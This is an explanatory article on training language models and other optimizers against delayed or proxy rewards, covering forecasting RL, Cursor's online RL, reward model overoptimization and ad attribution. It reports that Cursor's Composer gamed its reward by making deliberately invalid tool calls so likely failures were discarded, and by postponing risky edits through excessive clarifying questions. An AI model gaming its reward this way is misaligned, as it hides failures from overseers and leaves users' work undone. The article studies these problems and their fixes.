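Guessing is easier when the answer is one of a few options. *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model on geometry questions with diagrams raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points when the model had to write its own answer, but by only 5.6 when it chose from a list. The proposed remedy is to cut the model's reasoning off partway, let the model finish it several times, and give a higher reward if the final answers agree. This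 raised the main model's average accuracy by 0.9 to 7.7 points, depending on the training method.

Tests for computer code also have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports an experiment in which 8.82% of rewarded programs failed a stricter set of tests. An audit found that close to half of such failures were wrong code. The others included correct programs that the stricter tests had rejected by mistake.

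### Forecasting events that have already happened

Luck matters even more with real events. A 70% forecast can be good even if the event doesn't happen, so training needs a score that rewards accurate probabilities on average. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses the *log score*, which gives a forecast p a reward of log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it doesn't.

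Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% scores −0.61 on average, a forecast of 90% scores −0.76 and a forecast of 99% scores −1.39. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this one *strictly proper* because forecasting the true probability always gives the highest average score.

Turtel and colleagues generated 5,120 training questions from news reports, with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. For each question, the forecasting model saw only news published by the forecast date. A separate language model read later news and determined whether the event had happened. All the events took place after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff, so it couldn't have memorised the results. The forecasting model made four forecasts per question, and the training program compared their log scores using a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide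 by the standard deviation.

They then tested the model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. They measured its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Training lowered the score from 0.247 to 0.179, where lower is better. The original model barely beat answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The trained model also beat a model from the same family that had seven times as many parameters but not this training, which scored 0.211.

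Training a model to forecast past events requires no waiting, because the outcomes are already known and the model's forecasts can't affect them. Suppose a central bank cut its interest rate in December 2024. The training program can hide all news after October and ask the model for the probability of a cut. If one answer is 40% and another is 80%, the program can immediately score both against the recorded decision, as it could any other forecast.

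Past records are much less useful for evaluating actions, because they contain only the results of the actions people took. If a shop raised its prices last year and lost customers, the records don't include what would have happened at the old prices, so a model that recommends keeping the old prices has no recorded outcome to learn from. The same is true of a chatbot that advises someone to stay in a job when, in the records, that person quit.

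### Getting more from each event

Forecasts also avoid the problem of uniform groups. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, which describes training on about 10,000 past questions, notes that two forecasts almost never give exactly the same probability. Even a group of eight therefore nearly always contains better and worse answers. The Brier score made training more stable than the log score did, possibly because it limits the penalty for one bad forecast. If the model gives an event a 0.1% chance and the event happens, the log score is −6.9, but the squared error can't exceed 1.

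Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. On this scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Much of the score is easy to get, though, because answering 18.8% every time would score 22.3. That 18.8% is the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament.

One event can also supply several training tasks. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model forecast the same event on several dates, using only the news available by each date. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model searches for evidence itself, so the event's outcome also rewards good searching. Training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events, many with more than two possible outcomes. Giving every outcome the same probability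 scores 0.771. Training on several dates per event worked better than training on one.

Ye and colleagues also show that GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation can distort forecasts. In a large group, it pushes the model towards a target that differs from the true probabilities:

target for an outcome is proportional to (its true chance / standard deviation of the group's scores if it happens)

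Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the group's forecasts vary slightly around 70%. Under the Brier score, a small change in the forecast changes the score more when the forecast is further from the result, so the spread of scores is proportional to 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing by this spread makes the target odds 0.7/0.3 to 0.3/0.7, a probability of 84%. As the forecasts rise towards 84%, the target rises further, and the model becomes overconfident. Subtracting the mean score without dividing by the spread keeps the target at 70%.

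The quality of the questions matters too. *Curating the Future* reports that training on questions generated from the news made a model worse until the questions were carefully selected. If the model searches the web, developers also have to keep information from after the forecast date out of the results. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used several layers of filters to do this while training on more than 2,100 resolved questions. Their model's calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 search attempts per forecast instead of 3.8.

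### Learning from tomorrow's news

A system that forecasts events before they happen can't see the answers by accident, but it has to wait for them. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, built one that runs on a daily cycle:

1. At 20:00, the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day.
2. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question, and the system stores its searches, reasoning and forecasts.
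3. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results and calculates the Brier scores.
4. It uses the stored forecasts and their scores to update the model.

Han and colleagues trained three small models this way for eight days, then gave every daily version the same 500 questions on the same evening. Later versions were generally more accurate, and Brier scores and calibration also improved. The models could look up the odds on prediction markets, so part of the gain may have come from finding and copying other people's forecasts.

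Over five days, an average of 35.65% of the questions had no result available at the scheduled time, because a website hadn't published it yet or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discards these questions. An advertising model with a delay correction would keep such records as undecided and use the results when they came in. Discarding the questions wastes data and can introduce bias if, for example, official sources take longer to confirm bad news than good news. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

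### Training on users' responses

FutureWorld's models can't affect which results arrive on time, but an assistant in everyday use may be able to affect both the outcome and whether it enters the training data. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has trained two models on programmers' responses.

The first, Tab, suggests the next edit as someone types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the average reward for a suggestion is

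0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and the share that users accepted rose by 28%. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions.

The training method assumes that users were responding to the version it is updating, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

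The second model, Composer, carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the new version for any decline and releases it if the results are good.

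In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One was to deliberately make invalid requests to tools, such as malformed commands to read a file, on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid requests, so those failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid requests as failures. FutureWorld closes a similar loophole by giving an invalid forecast the lowest possible reward.

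The other problem was that Composer began to postpone risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but the reward didn't penalize asking too many. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the model was editing less and changed the reward. In CharacterFlywheel, by contrast, the reward model undervalued clarifying questions.

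Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real use makes gaming harder to hide because users notice when their work isn't getting done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This only helps with problems that users notice. Users usually respond within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, before most long-term faults in the code become apparent.

As models take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often, but they expect each response to be more informative because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. The longer wait makes it harder to keep the data current. If Cursor released a version every five hours, a bug that appeared after six months would come from a version nearly 900 releases old.

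### Restarting from a saved state

A simulator can return to the same moment and try a different action, which historical data doesn't allow. The simulated shop used for hindsight feedback did this for single purchases. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) does it for a whole business.

In the simulator SMB Bench, a language model is in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. In some versions, a restaurant that receives less than it ordered gradually orders less over the following weeks. The model can avoid these shortfalls by having the system buy the missing goods locally, at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. When an item is out of stock, the sales records also understate demand, because they don't include people who would have bought it.

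Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. The best, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. Bansal and colleagues examined nine of the models in 323 quarters where short deliveries drove customers away. In 69 of those quarters, the model wrote that its own short deliveries had reduced orders. It also extended protection to all customers within three days of writing this in only 12 of the 69.

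Bansal and colleagues first tried to train a smaller model on a fast proxy, a score for each morning's decision on how many onions to order. The score took into account that past sales understate demand when shelves are empty. Training raised this score but lowered the business's profit over 90 days. Products share delivery trucks, storage space and cash, so a large order that looked good for onions could cause problems for other products.

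Copying successful runs didn't work either. Bansal and colleagues trained a model on 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs of leading models. In 24 tests, the trained model took over an existing run from day 60. Errors ended 17 of these tests early, and none beat the run it had taken over from. The training records left out the leading models' private reasoning, which may partly explain the failure.

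Bansal and colleagues then trained a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, on final profit. The program picks a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run and restores the business exactly as it was. The model then finishes the quarter from that point four times, with the same chance events each time. A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends the quarter with more profit than the original run, and 0 otherwise. Since everything before that morning is identical, earlier decisions can't affect the comparison. Starting late also makes credit assignment easier, because the reward covers only 5 to 30 mornings of decisions.

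The advantage in this version is (reward − group mean) / group mean, so if one of four continuations succeeds, it gets +3 and each failure gets −1. But only 8 of the 16 groups contained both successes and failures. Every continuation failed in seven of the other groups and succeeded in one.

A pass-or-fail reward doesn't measure how much profit each continuation made, but rewards in dollars caused a different problem. Runs that ended in an error counted as a loss of $65,000. If one of four runs crashed and the others lost about $20,000 each, those three all got a large positive advantage, even if the original run had done much better. The share of continuations that finished fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the pass-or-fail reward on the same 16 starting states.

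Bansal and colleagues tested the trained and untrained models on a business that neither had seen, with the same instructions and 12 quarters each:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times per quarter the model withdrew protection | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

The model behaved much more consistently after training, but the profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. Detecting a true gain of $1,489 with 80% probability would take about 55 quarters per model. On a different business used for development, the trained model had the higher average only because one of the untrained model's quarters ended early and was counted as a $25,000 loss. Among the quarters that both models completed, the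 untrained model did slightly better.

The trained model was more consistent, but it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, largely because it kept too little stock. It had learned to protect customers but not to plan its orders accordingly. Training that starts on day 60 or later also can't affect how the model builds up stock and cash in the first two months, and Bansal and colleagues suggest starting from earlier mornings in future work.

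### Predicting the results of experiments

Restarting from a saved state still requires running every continuation to the end. In AI research, where models now propose experiments, one attempt can require training an entire language model, so researchers have begun to predict the results instead.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested such predictions against 2,653 real experiments, which had taken an average of 65 hours each on a high-end chip. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, which is 1 if the predictions put the experiments in the right order and 0 if they are no help. A language model averaged 0.506 across five research settings without past results, and 0.774 when its prompt included the results of earlier experiments from the same setting.

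Better rankings also led to better choices. In a simulated research project limited to 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with access to earlier results.

Results from other settings also helped, but they need interpretation. One proposed experiment changed how a small model called Nanochat used Muon, a training algorithm. A simple statistical method predicted an improvement because most similar experiments on other models had succeeded. The change made Nanochat worse, as the language model had predicted even without past results. Nanochat already used Muon, so the change differed from the ones that had helped elsewhere.

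The predictor also needs examples of failure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model that predicts the output and score of a machine-learning program without running it. The training data includes crashed runs because a predictor trained only on successful runs is least accurate on faulty programs, the ones a search most needs to avoid.

Using a predictor to choose experiments is safer than training on its predictions, because the researcher still runs the chosen experiments and sees the real results. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the riskier approach in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, training a model to propose improvements to small language models with predicted gains as the reward. They estimated that a typical training run would need to score 25,600 proposals, and that testing them all by experiment could cost over $16 million.

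Their predictor was a language model with 100 real results in its prompt. Early in training, it correctly picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. As training changed the proposals, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than chance. For example, it overrated a change to Nanochat's training algorithm that actually made results worse, and the share of Nanochat proposals using that change rose from 30% to 79%.

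Lin and colleagues corrected the predictor by pausing training at intervals, running some of the proposals it rated highest, and adding the real results to its prompt. After the first correction, the share of Nanochat proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%. With four corrections, the predictor was still 61% accurate at the point where the uncorrected version had fallen to 37%.

For the main evaluation, they stopped after three corrections and 200 real experiments, including the original 100. They then ran the model's proposals on tasks it hadn't seen. On standard language models, the average proposal made results worse before training but improved them afterwards. Data collection and training together cost about $56,000.

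With the same number of real experiments, running the highest-rated proposals led to an average improvement about 57% larger than running a random selection. A predictor's overestimates tend to be among the proposals it rates highly, which are also the ones training is about to reinforce.

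## How far can an optimizer run on its proxy between corrections?

Lin and colleagues could pause training and run experiments to correct their predictor, but a company whose outcomes take three months to arrive can't pause its optimizer for every correction. The optimizer changes its behaviour every day, while the outcomes that arrive today result from what it did three months ago. In the meantime, the optimizer may pass the point of *overoptimization*, beyond which raising the proxy lowers the true outcome.

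### Where the peak lies

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this point for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used the gold model's choices between pairs of answers to train proxies, which were other, mostly much smaller reward models. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

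They measured how far the language model had moved by its *KL divergence* from the starting model:

KL = average over the new model's answers of log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

- picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n): d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

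The constant α measures the initial gain, and β measures the strength of the later decline. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

If α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.0 when d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak is reached by choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 60,000 gives a higher proxy score but a true reward of only 0.66.

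Reinforcement learning takes time to cover this distance. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows at a steady rate. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.2, and outcomes take 30 days to arrive. True reward then peaks at 0.90, when d ≈ 4.5.

| Distance covered per day | Day of the peak | True reward on day 30 |
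|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 0.84 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 9 | −0.62 |

By the time the first outcomes arrive, the fastest system is worse than the untrained model. Its owner wouldn't know, because those outcomes result from what the system did on day 0. From day 30 to day 39, the incoming results would improve steadily while the true reward of the live system fell from −0.6 to −1.8.

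The constants in this example are invented, and real ones are hard to get because they depend on the method. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve a similar gain, so each method has its own safe distance. Gao and colleagues also point out that their curves leave out any mismatch between what raters choose and what people actually want. A gold model scores an answer immediately, so its score can't reflect whether advice turns out badly months later.

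*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to these models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

### How much data a longer run needs

A reward model trained on more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this but found no simple formula for it. In their experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

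Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a formula. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K,

attainable gain is roughly proportional to √(the smaller of log M and K)

The best of N random draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those 2M. A limit of K on the KL divergence similarly restricts the model to roughly the best of e^K draws. Setting K far above log M therefore adds risk without any attainable gain.

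Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained about 95–99% of the variation in peak reward, much more than M or the square root of M did. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. The pattern also held when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference.

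Going from 400 comparisons to 40,000 raises log M from 6.0 to 10.6 and the attainable gain by only a third. But the formula describes how gains grow once there is enough data to learn from, and 400 is well below the minimum that Gao and colleagues observed, so this estimate isn't reliable for a company with so few outcomes.

The theory also assumes that the company chose its comparisons in advance. Choosing them during training can be much more efficient. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a 9-billion-parameter model at Google DeepMind, with a larger model simulating the human raters. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting model, trained one reward model and then optimized against it. The most efficient method updated both the reward model and the model being trained after every 64 comparisons.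 It also generated 16 answers to each prompt and selected the pair on which its estimates of the rater's choice disagreed most. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the standard method's result with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate from their results to expect a thousandfold gain in efficiency at a million comparisons.

For example, asking a rater to choose between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." wastes a label, while asking them to choose between "positive" and "Neutral" is informative. A company that can afford only a few hundred follow-up surveys could use the same idea to choose which conversations to follow up. It couldn't copy the fast updates, though, because they relied on a simulated rater that answered immediately.

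### Retraining in rounds

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and every round starts on a fresh curve with the same constants, the gains add up to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, the benefit of retraining, moves the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. In the example above, four rounds would raise the best attainable reward from 0.90 to 3.6. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

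In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated rater. In each round they collected preferences on the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model and optimized against it. After one round, pushing the model past a KL of about 200 drove its true reward below zero. In the fourth round, the methods that restarted from the original model kept true reward above zero even at that KL. But most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still overoptimized somewhat.

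The two choices that made the most difference were which preferences to train the reward model on and which version of the language model to start each round from. Training the reward model on preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones, though it takes more compute with every round. Restarting the language model from its original version each time was the safest option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest version, a model that had overoptimized early could not recover, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. This result counts against Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round can build on the distance covered in earlier rounds.

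The simulated rater's preferences never changed, so old data stayed correct. But a bidder's old sales may reflect outdated prices, and pooling them with newer ones could do harm.

The new labels, like Lin and colleagues' corrections, have to cover the answers that optimization favours. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained models on scoring rubrics, lists of criteria for a good answer. With the initial rubrics, performance peaked early, then fell rapidly. Refining the rubrics over several rounds by comparing varied and excellent answers delayed the decline until late in training.

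Some researchers try to update the reward model without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to any answer containing an apology. The paper proposes also giving the reward model access to the language model's internal states, which differed between exploitative and normal answers. This may help detect a known kind of exploit, but it can't show how the advice turned out.

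### Brakes and their costs

If corrections can't arrive faster, the owner can slow the optimizer down. A common method subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward that grows with the model's KL divergence from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. The model ended closer to its starting point but earned no more true reward at any given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, and *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often leave some of the model's potential unused.

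Early stopping has a similar drawback. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), a paper on image generators, warns that it can end training too soon. However, the reinforcement-learning curve suggests that stopping too late is worse. Whatever the curve's constants, stopping at half the peak distance gives 85% of the maximum reward, while stopping at twice the peak distance gives 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak distance, the whole gain is gone. An owner who can't locate the peak should therefore err toward stopping early.

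Another option is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, so that an answer has to score well on all of them. Every model in such an *ensemble* has to run on every answer. The ensemble also can't correct an error that all its members share, which is likely if they learned from the same immediate ratings. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds did not significantly improve on using the latest one alone. With larger reward models, the ensembles nearly matched the results of pooling all the data.

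Meta's developers added a limit on the proxy itself after a failed release. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the reward model rated version 12 of their chatbot above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In a seven-day A/B test, the share of users who engaged with the chatbot hardly changed, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers now aim for a win rate of about 60%, treat 65% as the ceiling and watch for gaps between the win rates on user and tester prompts. The next three versions followed these rules and raised engagement again. This check is easy to run because it needs no outcomes, but the threshold is based largely on one failure, and engagement is itself a proxy.

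A seven-day test of each release can also miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose eight successive versions each lower monthly retention by 0.1 percentage points, starting from 90%. As in the earlier streaming example, detecting one of these changes takes 1.4 million people per group. A *long-running control group* that stays on the original version would eventually differ from everyone else by 0.8 points. Detecting that difference takes only about 22,500 people per group. Facebook's two-year test of its quality signals worked similarly.

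A control group makes slow outcomes easier to measure, but the company has to keep the old version running and withhold real improvements from the people in that group. The comparison also doesn't show which of the eight releases caused the harm. And if the harm takes two years to appear, the company still learns about it two years late.

### When updates keep an incomplete proxy useful

Even a perfectly measured proxy can fail if it leaves out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender whose designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four quantities can't add up to more than 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

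Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, neither of which can fall below zero:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but the true value peaks at 20 and ends below its starting level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two main conditions, optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy can eventually make the true value as low as you like. The conditions are that any sufficiently extreme change is impossible or undesirable, and that something the proxy omits can fall far enough.

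Regular updates can prevent the decline. At each update, the designer chooses a proxy made up of the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*:

sensitivity = extra true value from a small increase / extra use of the limited resource

At the start of the example, revenue and engagement each have a sensitivity of 0.25, compared with 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy includes the right two attributes. At 5.0 each, all four sensitivities are equal, so the designer should stop.

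The proof requires the optimizer to be efficient, meaning that it gives up diversity only to gain something in the proxy. Without this assumption, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The proof also assumes smooth trade-offs with diminishing returns. Around each state there is then a region in which a higher proxy score means a higher true value, and the updates keep the true value rising if

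speed of the optimizer × time between updates ≤ radius of that region

This is the kind of speed limit the earlier curves suggest, but it assumes that the designer can observe the current state, including everything the proxy leaves out. Suppose the optimizer raises revenue and engagement by one unit a month, and measurements of well-being take three months to arrive. After three months, the optimizer reaches the best point, but the designer is only then receiving measurements of the starting state, which suggest continuing in the same direction.

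If the optimizer could hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy would be a real gain. But a designer who can't list everything that matters would have trouble specifying what to hold constant.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

For some systems, most outcomes never arrive. Paul Christiano described this problem in 2016 as *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, in which the system sees its reward in only a few episodes but has to perform well in all of them. In the same year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discussed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one approach to *scalable oversight*, the problem of training a system on goals that are impractical to check often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a lost phone. Asking people whether they have lost anything would reveal mistakes, but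 people would not want to answer that question every day.

Suppose a chatbot company learns how things turned out after one conversation in a hundred. Like the video service with its surveys, it could predict the missing outcomes and train on those predictions. But the conversations it follows up mustn't differ from the rest in ways the chatbot can detect. If only subscribers get a survey, for example, training could improve the advice to subscribers while leaving the advice to everyone else unchanged or making it worse.

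*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* examines systems whose reward signal is sometimes false. If the errors are systematic, richer data, including semi-supervised data, can sometimes solve the problem completely. Randomizing the system's choices, so that it doesn't always pursue the highest apparent reward, gives partial protection under some assumptions. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* points out that a system that never observes its reward can learn only with further assumptions about that reward.

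### Harm that retraining can't undo

Corrections based on late outcomes work best when no single decision matters much. Christiano's *low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Advertising bidding is usually low-stakes, because better bidding can earn back the money lost in a few bad weeks. With Cursor's five-hour training cycle, annoying suggestions are low-stakes, but a fault that deletes a customer's data is not.

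A chatbot that gives personal advice can be low-stakes for the company but high-stakes for the user. If outcomes take six months to observe, the company can still improve next year's advice, but people who have already quit their jobs on the chatbot's advice may not be able to get them back.

Most learning theory, including the delayed-bandit results, assumes that a learner can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, each decision has some chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and the system has to maximise the product of these chances. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe each day has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 days. Trying every option and waiting for the outcome are therefore both poor ways to learn.

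Their alternative is to ask a mentor before acting. In general, a system must either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes, the system can ask less and less often while its shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a similar rule, under which the system acts alone in situations close to ones the mentor has already dealt with and asks in all others.

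*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes without further correction tends to cause a catastrophe, although simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. As with early stopping, the right amount is hard to find, and here the owner can't find it by going too far once and then correcting the mistake.

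Asking a mentor avoids that problem only if the mentor knows which action is safe. An experienced engineer can tell a coding assistant not to delete a database, but someone deciding whether to quit a job may have no such mentor, because a human adviser would also have to wait to see how it turns out.

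## Is the late outcome itself a safe target?

A completed sale is a better target than a lead form, and a renewed subscription is better than a click. But the customer might have bought without the ad, and the subscriber might have renewed out of habit. A system rewarded for either outcome may also find a harmful way to produce it.

### Sales that would have happened anyway

An ad platform attributes a sale to an ad that the buyer clicked on, or in some cases only saw, even if the buyer would have bought without it. Someone who types "eBay shoes" into a search engine is probably going to eBay anyway, but eBay used to pay for an ad above the free link to its own site.

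In 2012 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested what happened when eBay stopped advertising on searches containing its name. They turned off these ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine and kept them on Google for comparison. According to their 2015 paper, *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free results, so only about one in 200 paid visits had been extra.

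They then turned off eBay's ads for other searches in randomly chosen US regions. A simple comparison of past spending and sales had implied a return of over 4,100%, or about 1,600% after adjusting for time and place. The experiment found a return of −63%, with a 95% confidence interval from −124% to −3%. The ads brought in purchases from new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on clicks from frequent customers, who would have come to eBay anyway. A bidder trained on attributed sales would make this worse, because frequent customers are the most likely to buy after a click.

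In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tested whether an advertiser with enough data about each person could work out who would have bought anyway. They used 663 randomised ad experiments at Facebook, following an earlier study of 15. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own estimate of how likely the person was to respond. They ignored the control groups and tried to estimate each ad's effect by comparing people who saw it with people who were eligible to see it but didn't. One method matched similar people across the two groups. The other, *double machine learning*, used models of who sees the ad and who buys to remove the differences between the groups.

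The table gives the median *lift*, the extra conversions as a percentage of those that would have happened without the ad.

| Conversion | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as a page view | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

With a lift of 5%, the ad causes 5 of every 105 purchases, or just under 5%. With an estimated lift of 24%, the ad would appear to cause 24 of every 124, or about 19%.

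Gordon and colleagues think the problem lies more in the data than in the methods. Facebook runs an auction each time it can show someone an ad, and platforms usually don't keep all the details that decided the result. The errors in the estimates were smaller for campaigns seeking new customers than for *remarketing*, which targets people who have probably already dealt with the advertiser. Advertisers that choose to run experiments may differ from those that don't, so the median lifts may not apply to all advertisers.

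### Correcting daily figures with occasional experiments

An experiment takes weeks and withholds ads from possible customers, so a company can't run its daily bidding on experiments alone. But it can use one to correct the attributed figures:

multiplier = extra sales in the experiment / sales attributed to the ads in the same period

Suppose a furniture chain spends $40,000 a month on remarketing. It randomly splits two million people into two equal groups and shows the ads only to the first. That group makes 10,500 purchases and the other makes 10,000, so the ads caused about 500. The ad platform attributed 2,000 purchases to the ads, which gives a multiplier of 500/2,000 = 0.25. The chain runs the same kind of test on a campaign for new customers.

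| | Remarketing | New customers |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Attributed sales | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost per attributed sale | $20 | $40 |
| Extra sales | 500 | 800 |
| Multiplier | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Cost per extra sale | $80 | $50 |

Remarketing costs half as much as advertising to new customers per attributed sale, but 60% more per extra sale. If the chain will pay $60 for an extra sale, it can set the bidder's target at 0.25 × $60 = $15 per attributed sale for remarketing and 0.8 × $60 = $48 for new customers. The bidder still gets results every day, but now spends less on remarketing and more on new customers.

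The multiplier is a noisy estimate. The difference between the two groups has a standard error of √(10,500 + 10,000) ≈ 143 sales, so the 95% interval for the extra sales runs from about 220 to 780. The corresponding intervals are 0.11 to 0.39 for the multiplier and $51 to $183 for the cost per extra sale.

A single multiplier also treats every click in a campaign alike. The remarketing bidder has a lower target, but it still bids more for the people most likely to make an attributed purchase, including those who would buy anyway. If it gets better at finding people who would buy anyway, the true multiplier may fall to 0.15 while the chain still uses 0.25. The chain therefore has to repeat the experiment, and more often if the bidder is changing quickly.

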